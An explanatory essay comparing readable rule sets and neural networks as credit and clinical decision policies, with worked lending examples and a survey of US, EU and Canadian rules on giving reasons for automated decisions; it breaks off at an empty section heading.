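# Rule sets and neural networks as decision policies in finance and healthcare

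## Decision policies, rule sets and neural networks

A decision policy is a function that takes the facts of a case and returns an action. A bank's lending policy takes an applicant's debts, employment and payment record and returns "approve" or "decline". A hospital's treatment policy takes a patient's history and test results and returns a drug or a dose. Organisations have long written such policies by hand, as credit manuals and clinical protocols. They can also use software to search for a policy that leads to good outcomes, and the software can express that policy as a rule set or a neural network. A rule set is a collection of IF-THEN rules that a person can read. A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on unlabelled numbers called weights.

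The difference between rule sets and neural networks matters when somebody asks for the reasons behind a decision, such as an applicant who was refused, a doctor who doubts a recommendation, an auditor or a court. Rule sets seem to provide those reasons, and Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022) argue for them on that ground in *EVOTER*. Their system, also called EVOTER, finds rule sets by evolutionary search. It scores a population of candidate policies, then recombines and randomly changes the better ones. They advise developers to consider models of this kind where regulation requires explanations, which they say is the case in healthcare, insurance and finance. Judging that advice requires distinguishing between several meanings of "reason" and "explanation".

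### Predicting an outcome, choosing an action

A decision policy chooses an action, such as what a bank should do about a loan applicant, while a predictor is a model that estimates an outcome, such as whether the applicant will default. *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (2020) defines the predictor as a function that takes a context C and an action A and returns outcomes O, and the policy as a function that takes C alone and returns A. A policy found by searching for good outcomes is called a prescriptor. *Optimizing the Design of an Artificial Pancreas to Improve Diabetes Management* (2024), which applies the same scheme to diabetes care, explains why a search is needed. Past records show what followed the actions people took, so a predictor can learn from them, but they do not list the best action for each case. The search therefore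 uses the predictor to score candidate prescriptors instead of testing them in the real world, and a predictor used this way is called a surrogate.

A bank can turn a prediction of default into a lending decision only after it assigns values to the possible outcomes. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 10%. If the bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default, approval is profitable on average if the chance of default is below one in seven, so the bank approves. If a default costs $12,000, the cut-off falls to one in thirteen, and the bank refuses the same applicant. Adding the cut-off turns the predictor into a policy. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) use a credit scorer with this kind of cut-off as their running example in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*.

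Treatment decisions can go wrong in ways that changing the cut-off cannot fix. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes a model meant to sort pneumonia patients so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the rest. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, which matched the records because hospitals had given those patients intensive care and it had worked. A hospital that sent them home because of this prediction would have taken away the care that had kept their risk low.

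In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the example of an umbrella to show when a prediction is enough to make a decision. A forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella because everyone knows what an umbrella does, but a forecast alone is not enough when the effect of the action is unknown. For medical treatment, Y(1) is a patient's outcome with treatment, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and X is what is known about the patient. A risk-based policy ranks patients by E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without treatment. An effect-based policy ranks them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected difference that treatment makes. The two policies can pick different patients, and Raji and colleagues treat the choice between them as partly a choice of values, between protecting the worst-off and getting the most average improvement from limited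 resources.

A single system can also mix readable and unreadable parts. In Shahrzad and colleagues' diabetes task, evolved rules chose among 21 treatments, and the search selected which rules to keep using a neural network's predictions of readmissions and discharge outcomes. A reader can see from the rules which drug the policy picks, but why the search favoured that drug depends on the network.

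### The same three facts in a rule set and in a network

Here is an invented lending policy with three rules and a default.

1. IF the debt-to-income ratio is above 0.40, THEN decline (0.3).
2. IF the applicant has held the current job for at least 5 years, THEN approve (0.5).
3. IF the applicant missed at least 2 payments in the past year AND the debt-to-income ratio is above 0.30, THEN decline (0.4).

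Default: approve.

Each test inside a rule is a condition, and the number in brackets is a coefficient for how strongly the rule supports its action. Running the policy means checking every condition, collecting the actions of the rules whose conditions all hold, and resolving any conflict among them.

A network with one hidden layer can take the same inputs: the ratio *d*, the years in the job *y* and the missed payments *m*. This one, also invented, has two hidden units:

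$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 10d + m - 4)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\ y - 2m - 1)$$

$$\text{score} = 0.5 - h_1 + 0.5\,h_2$$

The bank approves if the score is above zero. Applicant A has a ratio of 0.45, six years in the job and two missed payments. The hidden units come to 2.5 and 1, the score is −1.5, and the bank declines. Applicant B has the same ratio and the same time in the job but no missed payments. The units come to 0.5 and 5, the score is 2.5, and the bank approves. In a real network, a training procedure or an evolutionary search adjusts all the numbers together until the network performs well, so nobody picks the 10 or the −2 for its meaning.

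No single number in the network gives the effect of a missed payment, because the effect varies between applicants. A first missed payment would lower applicant B's score by 2.0. It would lower the score of someone with B's job history and a ratio of 0.10 by only 1.0, because the first hidden unit stays at zero. A third missed payment would lower applicant A's score by 1.5. This network has eleven numbers, so a patient person can still trace all this by hand. The credit-scoring network in *PDx* (2025), with three hidden layers of 150 units each, has 79,051.

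A second obstacle is that quite different weights can compute the same function. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes two ways to change the weights without changing the output: reorder the hidden units along with their connections, or scale up what enters a unit of this type and scale down what leaves it by the same factor. In the network above, changing the first unit to max(0, 100d + 10m − 40) and its weight in the score to −0.1 would leave every applicant's result unchanged. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the ways the weights of a two-layer linear network can vary without changing the function it computes. They could arrange the hidden activity into the outline of an elephant without affecting the output. They also found that a network must adopt an internal layout that reflects the task if it has to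 withstand noise in its own weights, but not if it only has to withstand noise in its inputs or perform well on new cases.

Rule sets are also non-unique, so non-uniqueness doesn't fully explain how they differ from neural networks. Shahrzad and colleagues cut one evolved set from 47 rules to 29 by deleting those that never applied to the data, without changing its decisions on those data. In both versions, each condition is a test on named facts that comes out true or false for a given person. A single weight usually can't be read as such a test. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how often one can. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, had a language model write a short test describing those places, and checked the test on fresh text. In two ordinary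 models, 0.4% and 1.5% of the sampled weights passed the strictest check. In two models trained so that almost all weights are zero, 9.6% and 15% of the remaining weights passed. These were small language models, so the percentages don't carry over to a credit scorer, but they suggest that weights with a single describable function are rare unless a model is trained to have them.

### When rules disagree

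Applicant A matches all three rules of the lending policy, and applicant B matches rules 1 and 2. Each applicant's outcome depends on the method for settling conflicts between the rules, not just on the printed rules.

| Method | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| The first matching rule decides | Decline | Decline |
| The rule with the largest coefficient decides | Approve | Approve |
| Coefficients are added up by action | Decline (0.7 against 0.5) | Approve (0.5 against 0.3) |

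So one list of rules yields three different policies. Business software therefore includes the method in the specification. The Decision Model and Notation standard for business rules, published by the industry consortium OMG, attaches a "hit policy" to each table of rules. "First" returns the first match, another setting sums the outputs of all matching rules, and the default allows only one rule to match.

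EVOTER executes the first action in some tasks, and in others applies what Shahrzad and colleagues call a "hard-max filter", which selects an action "based on the action coefficients". That wording fits both the second and third rows of the table, and whether Applicant A gets the loan depends on which reading the programmers adopted. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a later system that evolves rule sets to imitate neural networks. It uses the same term and specifies that the class with the highest cumulative coefficient wins, as in the third row.

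The method also changes what each rule means. In *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) give the example of a flight covered by two rules, one giving a 72% chance of delay and the other 35%. If the first matching rule decides, the second rule has an unstated condition that the first does not apply. In the lending policy, rule 2 would read "IF the ratio is *not* above 0.40 AND the applicant has held the job for at least 5 years, THEN approve". Ranking rules by a score makes the extra condition even harder to see, because a reader cannot tell from the written rules which ones overlap. Yang and van Leeuwen's remedy is to learn rules that give similar answers wherever they overlap. If the policy instead adds up coefficients, several rules jointly produce the action, and no single rule need be decisive.

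The default rule applies when no other rule matches. It has no conditions and works as a final ELSE. Shahrzad and colleagues report that evolution often settles on the most common action as the default and then refines the other rules to catch exceptions. This keeps the policy short but makes default decisions awkward to explain. If a lender's default were "decline", an applicant declined by default would not have matched any rule for refusal, and a full explanation would have to list every approval rule and the test the applicant failed in each.

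### Transparency, explanation and justification

A policy is transparent when a person can read its mechanism and work out which action follows from the facts of a case, and by which steps. The lending rules are transparent once the reader knows the conflict method. However, a reader who could follow the steps may not do so. One of the evolved diabetes rules prescribes the drug glyburide when the yes-or-no input for ages 60 to 70 is at least 1.2 times the input for ages 10 to 20. The domain expert who put the rules into plain English for Shahrzad and colleagues wrote "any age except 60 to 70", but the test fails only for patients aged 10 to 20, because 0 is less than 1.2, and holds for everyone else, including patients in their sixties.

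A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces afterwards. SHAP divides a score into contributions from each input, while LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. Such explanations can be judged by their fidelity, meaning how closely they match what the model does. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, object that a formula fitted around one refused applicant need not hold for the next, just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following it elsewhere.

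Tajouri and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully readable algorithm for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper medical factors but then cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Nobody would accept this algorithm, even though everyone could see how it works. Their opposite example is paracetamol, which doctors have good reason to prescribe although how it works is still partly unknown. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even when nobody can explain it. Tajouri and colleagues would presumably ask for more, since they want the people affected by a decision to find it justified, and people who are given no reasons have little to accept or reject.

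One of the diabetes rules prescribes insulin only to patients who are not Asian and who meet certain other conditions. Because the rule is readable, anyone can notice the racial requirement and challenge it, which is an advantage over a network. Shahrzad and colleagues say that race is medically relevant there. It may be, but the rule itself contains no evidence for that, so a reader would have to check clinical studies.

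The literature uses "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. Shahrzad and colleagues use "interpretable" for behaviour that a person can make sense of without seeing its cause, and "explainable" for systems that are also transparent. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants used the terms in nearly the opposite way, applying interpretability to a model's internals and explainability to accounts of its outputs, whatever happened inside. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) holds that a model cannot, in general, be explainable without being interpretable, but by the interviewees' usage a black box with a post-hoc method attached is explainable and not interpretable. From here on, "transparent" and "readable" describe a mechanism that a person can follow,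 "post-hoc explanation" and "justification" keep the meanings above, and "interpretable" and "explainable" appear only where a source's wording matters.

### Overriding a case and editing a rule

People can intervene in an automated policy at two levels. One is the case override, in which a person replaces the system's action in a single case. Raji and colleagues cite a Kansas law that requires judges to follow a risk score's recommendation or record a reason for departing from it. Overrides work equally well on rule sets and networks because they change only the output.

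A rule edit changes the policy itself, so it applies to every later case. Suppose the bank uses the first-match method and a loan officer thinks applicant B deserves the loan. An override approves only B. Raising the threshold in rule 1 from 0.40 to 0.50 also approves B, but it approves applicant A too, despite A's missed payments, because rule 2 becomes the first rule that A matches. Kodavanti and colleagues count direct editing by experts among the advantages of rules over neural weights. An engineer can also change a weight, but the effect on any group of applicants depends on all the other weights, as the missed-payment example showed. Shahrzad and colleagues listed an editing facility for experts as future work.

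These distinctions leave several questions for evidence to settle. Does the law require a lender or hospital to disclose its mechanism, to give reasons for one decision, or to defend the decision as right? When several rules apply at once and their coefficients add up, which rule is the reason for the decision? Do evolved rule sets produce outcomes as good as networks do on the same task, and would a different team get the same result? EVOTER and NeuroRule share two authors and a company laboratory, and most of the direct comparisons use medical data. Can people who did not write the rules apply them correctly and spot the bad ones? When people overrule the system, do outcomes improve?

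## Legal texts: what must be explained for each decision

Shahrzad and colleagues recommend evolved rules where regulation requires explanations. Defenders of readable models often claim that regulation forbids any other kind. Both positions depend on what the legal texts require, who can demand it and for which decisions. A refused borrower in Ohio, a refused phone customer in Vienna and a patient whose insurer won't pay for a scan all have some right to reasons, but what they can demand differs. Bank examiners and medical regulators look for other documents, which those people don't see.

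### Refused borrowers in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars American lenders from discriminating and gives refused applicants a right to reasons. Its details are in Regulation B, a set of binding rules administered by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that refuses must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. If the notice doesn't state the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them and the lender has 30 days to answer. Lenders must send the same notice when they take adverse action on an existing account, for example by cutting a credit limit.

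A lender doesn't have to explain an approval and can announce one simply by sending the card. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give all its notices orally. So even in consumer credit, where American law is most demanding about reasons, lenders must explain only refusals and similar unfavorable decisions, not every decision.

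The notice must give specific principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice must list it even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

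An ECOA notice reveals little about how a bank reached its decision. Applicant A has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.45 and two missed payments. If the bank uses the invented lending policy and the first matching rule decides, A is refused under rule 1, and the notice should give "debt-to-income ratio" as the reason. It need not mention the threshold of 0.40, and it should leave out the missed payments because the policy stopped before reaching them. If the bank adds up coefficients instead, rules 1 and 3 together outweigh rule 2, so the notice should include the missed payments too. A bank using the invented network would probably name the same two factors, so A could get the same letter from a rule set and a network. Neither letter would argue that the decision was right. In Tajouri and colleagues' terms, ECOA notices require a brief explanation but no justification.

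Lenders also have some freedom in picking the principal reasons. The commentary describes two methods for credit scoring systems. Both report the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, where the average is taken over either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. Suppose a lender awards points for three factors and approves anyone who scores at least 60, and an applicant scores 42.

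| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall | Average among all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 10 | 22 | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 15 | 3 | 25 | 13 |
| Payment record | 20 | 24 | 4 | 26 | 6 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method yields debt and payment record, and the second yields debt and time in the job. Both notices comply, but an applicant would get different advice from each on what to fix before reapplying.

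The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to one of these. This is where post-hoc explanations come in. For a score that simply adds up points, SHAP assigns factor *i* the value

$$\phi_i = p_i - \bar{p}_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the applicant's points for that factor and the second term is the average in a reference group. This is the commentary's shortfall with the sign reversed, and the two official methods amount to two choices of reference group. So SHAP on an additive scorecard is hardly a legal novelty.

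A network with hidden units doesn't give each factor its own points to subtract, because the effect of one factor depends on the others. A lender can still run SHAP with barely approved applicants as the reference group and reasonably argue that the results are substantially similar to those of the first official method. But the commentary provides no way to test this argument, because both official methods assume that each factor has its own score. Whether the resulting reasons are accurate is a separate, mathematical question.

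The commentary also covers systems that combine scoring with a loan officer's review. If an applicant passes the scoring system but the officer refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the system scored the same facts. If the score falls into a grey band and an officer makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. When a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. Rule 1 works this way under the first-match method. A rule set has an advantage here because the lender can read the reason off the rule that fired.

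The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors behind that score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Disclosing those factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, so a lender whose network takes a credit bureau's score as an input must explain its own decision as well as the score.

### The withdrawn circulars and the rules that remain

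The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to machine learning. In Circular 2022-03, as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported, it told lenders that the requirement is the same for complex algorithms and conventional methods. A lender could not excuse itself by claiming that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a footnote, the bureau allowed lenders to use post-hoc explanations only if they could validate the explanations' accuracy, which it thought might be impossible for less interpretable models.

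In Circular 2023-03 (reproduced by Compliance Alliance), the CFPB (2023) said that a lender can't rely solely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms if the true principal reason isn't on it. The bureau also wanted lenders to give more detail. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit because of the kinds of shops the customer used, the bureau thought "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

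The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Companies that sell explanation software often still wrongly present them as current. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau gave general reasons for withdrawing many documents at once. It now wanted only guidance that was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and it saw no reason for anyone to have relied on guidance that was "generally non-binding". It added that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The bureau did not argue in the notice that the two circulars had misread ECOA.

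The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary remain, and most of what the circulars told lenders follows from them. The regulation does not exempt complicated models. A lender that can't find out which factors drove a refusal can't "accurately describe" them, whatever the status of Circular 2022-03. The warning against ticking the nearest available reason comes from Regulation B's appendix of sample forms. The copy on CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations and last checked this one for updates on 24 August 2026, still includes the instruction to add any missing factor to the form or to tick "other" and explain. Lenders have lost an official opinion on how to validate a post-hoc explanation and how detailed a reason drawn from unusual data should be, so they now have to work from the general wording on those points.

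A more recent amendment, which took effect on 21 July 2026, affects what a lender may have to justify. It removes from Regulation B all references to disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). None of the main changes that the law firm lists concerns the content of adverse action notices. But under disparate impact, a lender whose model relied on a harmful factor had to justify it by showing a legitimate business need. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that disparate impact analysis is often the only way to detect discrimination by AI models, because they mostly discriminate through neutral-looking proxies. The National Fair Housing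 Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed with three other organisations, asks a federal court to intervene against the rule.

Enforcement has weakened more than the legal text. In the withdrawal notice, the CFPB announced that it would limit its enforcement to areas where statute requires it, and noted that other federal and state authorities have overlapping powers. Refused applicants can also sue under ECOA, but to sue over a false reason, they would first have to suspect that it was false. A letter that says only "debt-to-income ratio" gives them little reason to suspect this.

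### Bank examiners and the definition of a model

Bank examiners, by contrast, check that a faulty model won't lose the bank money or put it in breach of the law. From 2011 they used guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve calls the same text SR 26-2 (American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, 2026).

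The new guidance covers how banks should develop, test, monitor and govern their models, and it gives customers no rights. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They stress that it contains no enforceable standards, so examiners won't criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It still covers conventional neural networks that score loan applications, and the OCC's bulletin contains no instruction to use a readable model instead.

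The guidance uses the term "model" only for complex quantitative methods that draw on statistics, economics or finance to turn data into "quantitative estimates". It excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theories "underpinning their design or use". If evolved rule sets fell under that exclusion, a bank could avoid model risk management by using them, which would be a practical reason to prefer them.

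If a credit committee wrote rule 1 of the lending policy, which refuses applicants with a ratio above 0.40, from experience, the exclusion would plausibly cover it. If an evolutionary search arrived at the same rule after scoring thousands of candidates against past loans, the exclusion probably would not cover it. The rule would be just as deterministic and readable, but statistical methods would underpin its design. A bank would therefore have to know where a rule came from, as well as what it does, to decide whether the exclusion applies.

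The new, narrower definition of a model leaves some room for dispute about whether a rule set qualifies. A bank could argue that its rule set doesn't, because it returns "approve" or "decline" and not a quantitative estimate. But the same argument would exempt a neural network that returns only "approve" or "decline", and it's hard to believe that the agencies intended that. Rules with coefficients also come close to producing estimates. When the lending policy adds up 0.7 for declining applicant A and 0.5 for approving, it is computing a kind of score. The question would have been easier under the 2011 guidance, which also counted mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions, because evolutionary search is plainly a mathematical technique.

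A surrogate that estimates defaults from past data counts as a model on any reading of the guidance. A bank that followed the guidance would therefore need to validate the surrogate it used to score candidate rules, even though the surrogate never processes customers' applications. This seems sensible. If the surrogate made the same kind of mistake as the pneumonia model did with asthma patients, the search would favour rules that scored well because of it, and the mistake would be hard to see in the finished rules.

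On 4 November 2026 the OCC announced a separate framework for examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US administration's current term for AI in general. In a footnote, the OCC says that the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more applicable to those that are. A bank with an ordinary credit-scoring network should therefore look mainly to the April text. Under the new framework, examiners may judge risk by the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication, so a readable system does not necessarily count as less risky. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

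The framework makes suggestions about explanation and documentation but creates no enforceable requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, which data it can use, which actions it could take, and when a person may need to review or suspend it. Explainability is one of about nine factors that a bank may weigh when it classifies a use by risk. The law firm also reports the OCC's view that AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged but may make it harder to "explain an outcome".

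On 23 November, Better Markets objected to the OCC's AI guidance for banks. In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group's director of AI, Evan LeFlore, asks how a bank can call its processes credible if it can't explain why a model refused someone. The group says the framework does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. LeFlore's colleague Phillip Basil adds that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks.

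Better Markets argued in August that ECOA "already demand[s] specific, accurate reasons" and that regulators should enforce it, so its demand for a guaranteed explanation is better read as a complaint about supervision than as a call for a new right. If an examiner doesn't check whether the reasons in a bank's letters match its model, probably nobody does. Supervisors have been moving away from such checks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports new standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. A misleading refusal letter costs a bank very little, so it could easily count as a documentation problem.

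### Automated decisions in Europe and Canada

In the European Union, the right to reasons comes from data protection law and covers much more than credit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the article permits such decisions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

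The EU's Court of Justice largely settled that argument on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract that would have cost about €10 a month, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked how the agency had reached that result, and the agency resisted, partly by claiming trade secrecy. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's own data. A controller must provide this explanation even if doing so is difficult. If it invokes a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

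Under the ruling, a complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not count as an adequate explanation, and neither does a detailed description of every step. A bank therefore can't meet the requirement just by publishing a network's weights or printing its rules. An applicant who received all 29 rules of a policy like the evolved diabetes set, together with the method for settling conflicts between them, would have the complete mechanism but might still not understand the decision.

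Second, the court suggested that a controller could explain how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. A controller can do this with a network. The invented network gives applicant A a score of −1.5. With one missed payment instead of two, the score would be 0.5 and the bank would approve. With two, A would need a ratio below 0.30 to be approved. Anyone can find these answers by changing an input and running the network again, without interpreting its weights, and the same method works on the network with 79,051 parameters. When there are many inputs, somebody still has to decide which changes to report, because a list of every change that would lead to approval would be as unhelpful as the formula.

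A rule set makes the same exercise easier but not automatic. Under the first-match method, A would need a ratio of 0.40 or lower. To be sure of that, the bank has to check which rule applies once rule 1 no longer does. Here the bank would approve A under rule 2 because of the six years in the job, but for another applicant rule 3 might apply next.

Article 22 may not apply if a person makes the decision and the system only advises. However, the court held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws heavily on it. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone who relies on the exact text should check the proposal's status.

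The EU's AI Act will fill part of the gap. Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. Software that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device isn't on that list, so a patient given a drug on such software's advice has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The article also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mainly adds coverage of decisions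 in which a person took part.

Loan applicants probably can't count on Article 86 of the EU AI Act before 2 December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk category. A 2026 amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties to that date for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

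Once the duties apply, Article 13 will require developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. This design requirement comes closer to favouring readable models than anything in the GDPR. But the standard depends on what users need, so a developer could try to meet it with documentation and post-hoc explanations. The Act doesn't exempt evolved rules. A recital excludes systems based on rules defined by people alone, but a rule set produced by evolutionary search doesn't fit that description. European and American drafters have therefore drawn a similar line, based on where the rules came from.

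Canada separates the bank's duties from the customer's rights. Guideline E-23, from the federal financial supervisor OSFI, sets expectations for how banks and insurers identify, document, validate and monitor models, but it gives refused borrowers no rights. OSFI published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model is broader than the American one and includes empirical and judgmental assumptions as well as statistical techniques and machine learning. An evolved rule set fairly clearly falls within it. The guideline calls for more explainability as a model's risk increases, but it doesn't prohibit neural networks.

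Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy law has let a person subject to a fully automated decision ask which personal information the organisation used and for the reasons and principal factors behind the decision. This is a duty to name factors, like the American adverse action notice, and a neural network with accurate post-hoc reasons could satisfy it. The Quebec duty also covers decisions other than refusals.

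### Clinical software and insurers' denials

In American healthcare, no general federal rule entitles patients to the reasons behind a software recommendation. The best-known legal test concerns the doctor rather than the patient, and it determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software.

Congress created the test in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that supports a health professional's decisions is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information and support or provide recommendations to a professional. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device, and depending on the risk the developer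 may need the FDA's permission before selling it. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, many of them neural networks that analyse scans.

A developer can avoid device regulation if its software lets a doctor check the basis of each recommendation. Readable rules may be an easy way to qualify, depending on what "basis" means. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA advised developers to summarize in plain language the logic or methods, the data behind them and the results of validation, and to show which information about the patient was missing or unusual. The guidance listed machine learning among the possible methods, so it doesn't exclude neural networks by name, but a network's developer has to supply enough background for a doctor to reach an independent view.

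The evolved diabetes rules show that a policy can be readable without explaining the basis for its decisions. A doctor can read the rule that reserves insulin for patients who are not Asian, but can't review its basis without clinical evidence from elsewhere. A network accompanied by a good summary of relevant trials might give the doctor more to review than the rule alone. The search that found the rule also relied on a neural network's predictions, so an explanation of the rule's basis would have to cover that network too.

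The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed it in one respect. It had been wary of software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against such software where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. That would help few policies that pick one of 21 diabetes treatments, because more than one is often reasonable for a given patient. A developer could show several matching rules and the treatments they support, but the policy would then give advice instead of making the decision.

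A separate regulation, issued in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, prohibits hospitals and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". From 1 May 2025, it also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The regulation covers both paper flowcharts and neural networks. A hospital that adopted the insulin rule would have to examine it. The trait is easy to find in that rule because the text includes the word "Asian", but a hospital can also find it in a neural network's list of inputs. In both cases, a trait that enters through a proxy, such as a postcode, is much harder to find.

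Patients have stronger rights when an insurer refuses to pay. For health plans that employers provide, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act requires written notice of the specific reasons in language the patient can understand. Labor Department regulations also require the plan to cite the provisions it relied on. If the plan used an internal rule, guideline or protocol, it must supply it or offer a free copy. If it found the treatment medically unnecessary, it must explain the scientific or clinical judgment, applying the plan's terms to the patient's circumstances, or offer to provide that explanation free.

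That last duty is closer to justification than anything in ECOA. A lender can give "age of automobile" as its whole reason, but an insurer that wrote only "age of patient" would not have explained a clinical judgment. A list of influential inputs from SHAP would fail for the same reason. With an evolved rule, the plan could meet the duty to disclose internal rules by handing over a copy, but the glyburide rule that compares one age bracket with another contains no clinical judgment to explain. Whichever kind of policy produced the denial, someone with medical knowledge would have to supply the reasoning, and might invent a respectable reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

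Since January 2026, a federal rule on prior authorisation has also required Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid programmes and some other insurers to give the doctor a specific reason when they refuse to approve a treatment in advance. The rule doesn't cover drugs. An insurer using a neural network could give this kind of notice if it could reliably identify the reason for the refusal, much as a lender can under ECOA.

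### The closest thing to a mandate for readable rules

The strongest case for a legal requirement to use a readable policy comes from Medicare Advantage, the part of the US programme for older people that private insurers run. Since January 2024, these insurers can create their own criteria for medical necessity only where Medicare's are incomplete. They must base the criteria on widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature, and they must publish the criteria, the evidence and the rationale. An insurer could hardly comply by publishing a neural network's weights as its criteria, but it could publish a rule set. If evolutionary search had found the rules in claims data, the insurer would still need to show that clinical evidence supports them, because a search that maximises a surrogate's score does not ensure this.

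ECOA, the GDPR and Quebec's law require reasons or an understandable account of a decision. The Cures Act favors software whose basis for a recommendation can be reviewed. SR 26-2 and E-23 cover how an institution manages its models, and SR 26-2, the American guidance, can't be enforced. A bank can lawfully use a neural network to refuse loans if it can identify the true reasons for each refusal, so the main legal argument for evolved rules is that they make it easier to identify those reasons and to prove they are the true ones. How much easier depends on whether a rule set with overlapping rules and summed coefficients gives a clear reason for each decision.

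## How evolutionary search builds rule sets and neural policies

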